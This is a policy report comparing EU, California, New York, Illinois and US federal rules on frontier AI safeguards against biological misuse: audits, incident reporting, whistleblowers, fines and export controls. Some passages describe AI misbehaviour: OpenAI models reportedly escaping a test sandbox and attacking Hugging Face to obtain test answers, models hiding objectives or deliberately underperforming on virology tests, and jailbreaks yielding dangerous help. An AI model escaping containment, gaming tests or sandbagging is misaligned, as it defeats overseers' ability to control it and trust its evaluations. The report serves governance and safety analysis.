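| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | Assessment and reporting of different model versions | Guidance on when each version needs its own tests |
| Set up biological monitoring, escalation and incident reporting | "Appropriate" monitoring after release, plus reports of serious incidents | Guidance on biological warning signs; a revised Code for compulsory new steps |
| Report how well safeguards resist biological misuse | Tests of safeguards, and a description of their limitations | Guidance on common measures |
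| Link capability thresholds to named responses | A general description of the safeguards for each tier | A revised Code to require more detail |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | A risk estimate in any adequate format | A template from the AI Office; a revised Code to make it compulsory |

Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code according to the AI Office's guidance, so the Office can achieve a good deal through guidance. It could explain, for example, that "appropriate" monitoring includes checking what share of traffic passes through a biological filter. Guidance would be a weaker basis for removing a choice that the Code expressly gives developers, such as whether to express a risk as a number or in words. A developer can adopt any of the five priorities now, although a common format would need other companies to use it too.

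An earlier GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), covers safeguards in more detail. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass safeguards and what the model can do once they have, separately for each major way of offering the model. The report also supports trusted access for vetted researchers, with additional oversight to compensate for looser restrictions on the model.

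Standard reporting would help the AI Office most if it standardised how companies describe their tests more than which tests they run. A common form could require each company to state who took part, what tools the comparison group had and which safeguards were active. A compulsory list of tests would be riskier. If the EU had required the DNA-screening test that Anthropic plans to drop, companies might have to keep running it after they stopped trusting the result.

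In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in July 2027. Until then, signatories can continue to report biological uplift in their own formats unless the AI Office acts sooner.

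## How compliance is checked and punished

When Alder, the hypothetical developer, quietly switched off its biological filter for business customers, it violated California's and New York's laws and departed from the EU Code. The change would come to light only if an outside evaluator or auditor found it, an employee reported it, or someone misused the model so badly that Alder had to disclose an incident.

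### Outside evaluators and auditors

Signatories to the EU Code must have independent external evaluators test a model for CBRN and other systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models. A signatory can skip external evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

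The exception for a failed search is important in biology because few organisations have knowledge of virology, skill in testing models and adequate security. A company that set very high requirements could use the exception often, but it would have to justify doing so to the AI Office in its Model Report.

SecureBio, one of the few specialist evaluators, says it tests versions of a model as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools and safeguards, and also requests helpful-only versions without filters. It has published reports on some models, including GPT-5.5, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary.

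California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors took part in assessing each new model. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's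 fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

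| | Who must examine the model or the company? | What do they examine? | Who receives the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's risks | AI Office |
| California and New York | Nobody from outside | Nothing, unless the developer chooses | The public, as a summary of any outside involvement |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Compliance with the framework and publication duties | The public and the state, with redactions |

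### An audit of the plan and a test of the safeguards

The Illinois audit will check whether a company did what it promised. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to run a biological filter on every request. An auditor could confirm from the system's records that the filter ran on every request all year and correctly report that Alder had complied, even if the filter missed half of the dangerous requests. The auditor would have no obvious reason to measure the filter's success rate unless Alder had promised a particular one.

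An audit of this kind would probably still have caught Alder's change in May, and it could catch an accidental gap like the eleven months in which many Anthropic contractor conversations went without biological filters. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, so if Alder had told customers that its filter stopped nearly all dangerous requests, an auditor would have grounds to test the filter. The act requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but does not require anyone on the team to know biology.

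Testing whether the safeguards work requires different methods. In a June 2026 report, GovAI says that developers have no agreed way to judge their biological safeguards. It proposes that companies test them on shared sets of requests and publish the results for each category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests the safeguards wrongly block.

Breaking test results down by topic matters because a high overall score can hide a weakness in one area. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of 900 dangerous test requests about toxins but only 60% of 100 about viruses. It blocks 951 of the 1,000 requests overall, or about 95%, but lets through four in ten of those about viruses.

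The false-positive rate matters because dangerous requests are presumably very rare. If users send 10 million biology requests in a month and 100 of them are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A company that published only the 95% figure would leave out the harmless requests it blocked.

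GovAI also recommends separate results for each way of offering a model, which would reveal gaps in coverage. If Alder's filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 80% of traffic, it stops at most 76% of all dangerous requests, assuming they are spread evenly across traffic. Determined users would look for the unfiltered 20%, so the real figure would probably be lower.

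Two of GovAI's seven recommendations concern how safeguards change over time. One is that developers specify how their safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even if it has not reached the next capability threshold. Otherwise, under a framework with only two widely spaced thresholds, a model that had barely passed the lower one could have the same protection as a model just short of the higher one. The other recommendation is that developers report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings, such as a jailbreak.

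GovAI acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete. Current tests mostly examine the model and its filters, and leave out account checks and monitoring after release. GovAI sketches how evaluators could combine results from all these layers into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a given release had enough protection against a given kind of attacker. Companies can also tune a filter to the requests they expect in a shared test, so evaluators would need to keep some of the test requests secret and replace them regularly.

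Tests of the model's abilities also need clear reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed a reporting standard called STREAM, initially for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM is meant to let outsiders see what a test measured, how the company ran it and how the result affected the company's decision. An Illinois auditor could use both documents as a reference, but no law requires a developer to follow either.

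### Claims that behavioural tests cannot support

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that even better red teaming and benchmarks would leave some important claims unproved. These tests record what a model does. One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but the tests cannot prove that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during the test leaves the same record as one that never had it.

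One paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a specified kind of robustness. It objects to relying on them for claims with very serious consequences, including the claim that a model's catastrophic abilities stay within a known limit.

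That last claim matters most for biology. Testing a helpful-only version of a model avoids the problem of refusals, but a model that deliberately did badly on virology questions would still look less capable than it was. This means only that a poor score can't rule out deliberate underperformance, not that it happens often in practice.

A test can prove that a filter is weak much more easily than it can prove that the filter is strong. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation also assumes that real attackers behave like the testers, but an attacker who finds a new method may succeed nearly every time.

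Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that look for patterns in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators need access to the model's weights or internal activity to do this, and they currently seldom have it. Seth and Sankarapu propose extending the voluntary access that developers already give some evaluators, and limiting in legal texts how much behavioural evidence can count. They concede that these internal methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone.

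They write that California's SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, but the act does have civil penalties. They also rate it as relying on evidence that outside verifiers cannot currently obtain. But SB 53 requires a developer to summarize its assessments, not to prove that its model is safe, and an honest company can provide that summary while admitting that the assessments are inconclusive. The argument is stronger for the EU Code, because a signatory must conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

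### Which incidents developers must report

All three states use the same list of "critical safety incidents", which AGORA reproduces in its copy of SB 53:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

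Biological misuse falls mainly under the second item, so a developer probably has to report an attack only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The Act and the EU Code use a lower threshold, under which an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

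| | Who receives the report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU Code | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |

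New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026). Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test. A company in either state therefore can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, after discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

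The EU allows ten days to report a fatal biological attack, compared with New York's three. It partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and to send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The public will see little of this. CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies given to the governor and legislature may be redacted. New York and Illinois also exempt the reports from disclosure. Each state will instead publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

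### A user who gets dangerous help but harms nobody

Suppose a user finds a jailbreak and, over several weeks, gets Alder's model to give expert help with growing and spreading a dangerous virus. Alder's monitoring staff discover the conversations, close the account and fix the weakness. The user never enters a laboratory, and nobody is hurt.

None of the three state laws requires Alder to report this. No catastrophic risk has materialised, the weights are safe, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that have already occurred. Even if the user's messages suggested an attack the following week, it would not clearly require Alder to warn anyone. Most companies would presumably call the police, but these laws leave that decision to them.

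The jailbreak is not a serious incident under the EU Code either, because it led to no harm. The AI Office might still learn of it through an update to Alder's Model Report, which would be required if the jailbreak materially undermined Alder's reasons for considering the biological risk acceptable. The Code mentions near misses among the events that can make an update necessary. If Alder judged that the jailbreak was minor and that the fix restored the original level of protection, the Office might never learn of the case.

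The results change as the harm grows. In the table, each person who obtains biological help gets expert-level information that is not publicly available in a similar form.

| What happens | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets dangerous help and harms nobody | No report | No incident report, but possibly an updated Model Report |
| The user grows a pathogen and one person becomes seriously ill | No report | Report within 15 days |
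| An attack kills ten people and injures nobody else | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
| An attack kills 60 people | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report within 10 days |
| A thief copies the weights, with no injury so far | No report | Report within 5 days |

The attack that kills ten people is the least certain of these cases. A state could argue that a catastrophic risk had begun to materialise, particularly if the attacker had intended to kill thousands.

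A high threshold is partly justified, because users constantly try to get around safeguards and a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. However, a successful universal jailbreak for biology is rare and important enough to report before anyone is harmed. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, and an early report could help the authorities stop an attack. The present state duty mostly helps them understand an attack that has already happened.

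An incident in July 2026 exposed the same gap, although it concerned hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, was apparently an attempt to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

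KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or was injured and the act excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion is narrower than KQED described, covering only deception in a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could still argue that its models had attacked another company without deceiving their developer in the way the act describes. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished.

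### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who both knows that a company has switched off a biological filter and has a reason to tell the authorities. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee is protected if they have reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists, even if they turn out to be wrong. The law covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but does not list reports to journalists.

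A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist who tests Alder's models would qualify, but a salesperson who learned that Alder served business customers without a filter probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors from the new protection, although AI companies often use outside specialists for biological red teaming.

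The protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can temporarily block retaliation while the case continues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them. The protection also applies to reports of dangers from a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models, which the rest of SB 53 does not cover.

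Illinois has adopted most of these rules. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who disclose violations in good faith. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general employment law.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press. The AI Office has a confidential channel for reports of violations. An outside red teamer who discovered that Alder had left its worst biological result out of its Model Report would be protected under the directive, but not under California's new rules.

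### Maximum fines

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the AI Act intentionally or through negligence.

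For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the difference is large:

| | Maximum for one violation | Share of annual revenue | Equivalent time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, after a first violation | $3 million | 0.03% | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| EU | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 300 violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to match one maximum EU fine. SB 53 has no rule for counting a violation that continues for months. If a court treated Alder's missing filter as one violation and its false public statement as another, Alder would face at most $2 million in California and $4 million in New York.

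The analysis of California's amendments also shows that lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. Even $10 million would have been only 0.1% of Alder's revenue. If removing the filter kept a $50 million contract, the possible state fine would do little to deter Alder, particularly if it thought it was unlikely to get caught. Alder could still lose customers over a public lawsuit, and victims of an attack could sue it under other laws.

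The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the EU market, and this power could matter more than the fine. The penalty provisions in the state acts authorize only monetary penalties, so a company could pay for its past violation without having to restore the filter, unless the attorney general found another legal basis for ordering it to do so.

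### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a fine in the four months since. Four months is a short time for such a case, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. Much of the AI Office's early work, such as questioning a company about its Model Report, would also take place in private, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence of whether companies are complying.

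California's reporting system is running. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where developers and the public can report incidents and large developers can submit summaries of risks from internal use. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Its first combined report is due from 1 January 2027 and may well contain no biological incidents. That would be reassuring about major attacks, but it wouldn't show whether any users had obtained dangerous help without acting on it.

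California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, does not appear to have brought a public case yet. The best-known allegation came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, which accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, February 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

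OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy. The company said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a plan that the company wrote for itself. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements does not cover the duty to follow a framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading would not automatically settle the case. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and it might also have to decide whether the safety report explained the framework or changed it, because a material change requires a revised framework and a published justification. The same argument could easily arise over a biological threshold that depends on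 whether a model can "significantly help" someone.

Other states have meanwhile turned to laws that are not specific to AI. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they said the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. None of the three states with a frontier AI law signed it. The letter was a warning and not a finding of wrongdoing, but it shows that officials can investigate an incident that SB 53 does not require a company to report.

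The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop its evaluations of advanced hacking until it could show they were safe to run. A similar demand about biology would stop tests of unprotected models. These tests are a source of risk, but they also provide much of the evidence on which the safety frameworks depend.

In their November report for Carnegie, Singer and colleagues argue that California's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They highlight decisions about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also conclude that the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors now have a direct stake in the outcome, since one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services,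 another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 gives the state only limited power to verify what companies report. The Office of Emergency Services can receive reports, but the act does not authorise it to inspect a company's systems or test its models. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a developer that refuses access.

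## United States federal policy: voluntary testing, export controls and proposed laws

No federal statute requires AI developers to test their models for biological risk or to limit the biological help the models give. For less than 15 months, an executive order required some developers to report their biological test results. Since January 2025, the federal government has relied mainly on agreements that companies can leave. In June 2026 it forced one developer to withdraw its best models, but that dispute was about hacking.

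### Biology in federal policy, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training models above the order's computing thresholds, which included a separate one of 10^23 operations for biological models, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red teaming. The order specifically mentioned tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

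The order only required companies to report results, so a company with an alarming result did not have to add a filter or delay the release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. After that, the United States had no federal rule that treated biological design models as a separate class.

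*America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, addressed biology again. It lists what the administration wants agencies to do and does not bind companies. Its biosecurity section makes three recommendations. Institutions that receive federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Suppliers should have a way to share information about suspicious customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, should work with security agencies to build and update tests of AI's national security risks. Elsewhere, the plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for risks that include biological weapons. It does not specify what should happen to a model found to be dangerous.

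### Screening orders for DNA

Screening controls access to materials. A supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This can stop an attacker whichever model they used, including an open-weight model whose refusals have been trained away, so it covers some cases that biological access controls miss. It can fail if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen, or if a design tool produces a harmful sequence unlike any on the supplier's list.

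A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of buying synthetic DNA with federal research money. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed that deadline. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still making recommendations on screening in August 2026. No federal law appears to require every supplier to screen, and a condition on research grants does not cover purchases made with private money.

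### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and continued the testing. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced agreements on 5 May 2026 that give CAISI access to several leading developers' frontier models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says CAISI's evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

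These agreements come closer than any other part of federal policy to checking biological access controls. Government testers can work with people who know classified details of past weapons programmes, which private evaluators usually cannot. Government testers can also compare unreleased models from competing companies more thoroughly than any developer can.

But CAISI has no power to make a company take part, and a company that does take part doesn't need CAISI's approval to release a model. If Alder, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, learned from CAISI that its biological filter was easy to bypass, it could still release the model the next day. California might then hold Alder to its own published framework, but no federal rule would apply.

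### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is the administration's main statement on frontier models, and it is entirely about cybersecurity. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft in May, saying he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of" the American lead, Newsday reported. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change in the version he signed was that the 90 days became 30.

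Section 3 sets out the process in the text published by the Federal Register:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a particular model has reached it.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
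4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no date by which anyone else must get the model. Press reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order also does not define a trusted partner. The term has little to do with trusted access in biology, since the order is aimed at power companies and hospitals' computer systems and makes no provision for vaccine laboratories.

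A model's biological ability does not affect whether the order covers it. The NSA would have no reason to designate a model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking, so the government would not be offered early access to it under the order. A model that is good at both would be covered because of its hacking ability. Officials could then ask to test its biological ability during the 30 days, but the order does not require this. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and the health department has no named role.

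This gap is smaller in practice than the text suggests, because the leading general-purpose models have tended to improve at biology and hacking at the same time, and CAISI's separate agreements cover biology. The gap is widest for biological design tools, which have no hacking ability to measure.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration had no choice about this, because a compulsory licence needs a basis in statute and the order cites none for that purpose. The disclaimer means only that this section creates no licensing power. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department apparently used one of them ten days later.

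### The framework that nobody has published

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

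Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three who said that it deals with cybersecurity risks, concentrates on the top models from American developers and exempts open-weight models. Open-weight models have been less capable than the best closed ones, but the exemption would still matter in biology because testing before release is one of the few controls that work on them.

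More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could face conflicting requirements from Washington and the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model under the AI Act.

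Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the list of risks the framework covers or the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for partners. Both changes would help address hacking risks, but the administration would have to widen the order or write another one to cover biology as well.

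### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the department's action the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

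The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein's best guess was that it relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under a 2018 statute. The regulations cover technical information as well as goods, and treat giving controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the usual period for public comment. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes a phrase about "emerging and foundational technologies" as the letter's justification. The same phrase appears in the 2018 statute, which supports Rozenshtein's reading.

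The strength of that basis depends on what the department thought Anthropic was exporting, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The model's weights fit the regulations best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. Dangerous answers might also be covered, because the regulations apply to information necessary to develop or use controlled items. The case for treating any use of the model as an export is the weakest, because export rules have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. For that reason, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to some remote access.

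The two sides agreed that someone had found a jailbreak but disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

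Neither account involves biology. When the government had Fable 5 withdrawn, the model's biological filter was unusually strict and blocked almost all biology queries. The withdrawal affected all customers, including biologists.

After a meeting at the G7 summit in mid-June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI reported that the White House and the company were working on a way to assess how severe a flaw in a model is. Fable 5 was back in use by 7 August, when Anthropic introduced the narrower biological classifier.

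### Could export controls protect against biological misuse?

The same reasoning could apply to biology. The Commerce Department's control list includes many dangerous pathogens and toxins, and some of the technology for producing them. If a model gave a foreign user a controlled production method, the department could argue that the developer had exported that method.

Export controls would be a poor substitute for a biological safety rule. They depend on nationality, so they do not restrict an American who wants to make a weapon. They also generally do not apply to published information, though a model may help a novice a great deal by explaining published work. An export-control letter to one company sets no standard for the others. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

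The episode suggests a practical use for account checks, since a developer that knew who its users were could have obeyed the letter by cutting off only some of them. Trusted access schemes collect this information about a few scientists. Collecting it about everyone would make future orders less disruptive but would considerably reduce users' privacy.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this limited release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto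 Licensing System* quotes these statements and the Axios report.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's launch | 26 June 2026, at launch |
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview |
| Legal basis | Probably export control law | None cited; OpenAI agreed |
| Stated reason | A jailbreak that could help with hacking | None in the company's announcement |
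| Role of biology | None in either side's account | None mentioned |
| Outcome | Fable back in use by 7 August at the latest | Clearance for a broad launch reported on 8 July |

The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 was short compared with the weeks or months Anthropic said it would have needed to refine Fable's biological classifier before launch. The government could use a similar pause to test a model's biological safeguards, but it has not said that it did so during this one.

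### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together create a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It says no single step does this, but the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request in June, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

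The administration says it works with companies and does not regulate them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance made this case when the White House presented its September accord. According to Sacks, the action against Anthropic was a reluctant last resort after the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The June order's disclaimer supports the administration's claim in a formal sense, since no law requires a developer to ask permission.

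Critics are right that the government put pressure on AI companies in June, but its actions did not amount to licensing. A licensing system has published criteria, applies to every company and usually allows an appeal. In June, one company received an order and another received a request, and neither the threshold nor the reasoning was public. Companies can't easily tell what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether it is treating rivals equally. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the public has no way to find out. RUSI makes a similar comparison with the EU, where the AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under powers set out in a public law.

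Just Security adds that the largest companies may be willing to cooperate even without a threat, because a firm that helps to write the rules and becomes a trusted partner gains an advantage over smaller competitors.

The argument over whether the administration runs an informal licensing system has limited relevance to biological access controls. The known conditions of any such system concern hacking, so a model with weak biological safeguards could pass. In one sign of wider federal influence, Anthropic has said that it kept biology and chemistry researchers on its older Opus models while it set up access to Mythos-class models with the US government. This suggests that federal officials had some say in which scientists could use the strongest models, though no published rule sets out how.

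### The accord of September 2026

Biology came back into federal policy on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

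- internal controls that monitor models for risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

As written, the third layer goes further than any of the state laws. Auditors under the Illinois law will check whether a company followed its own plan, whereas the accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls are working. Doing that properly would require the auditor to try to get past the biological filter and measure how often it failed.

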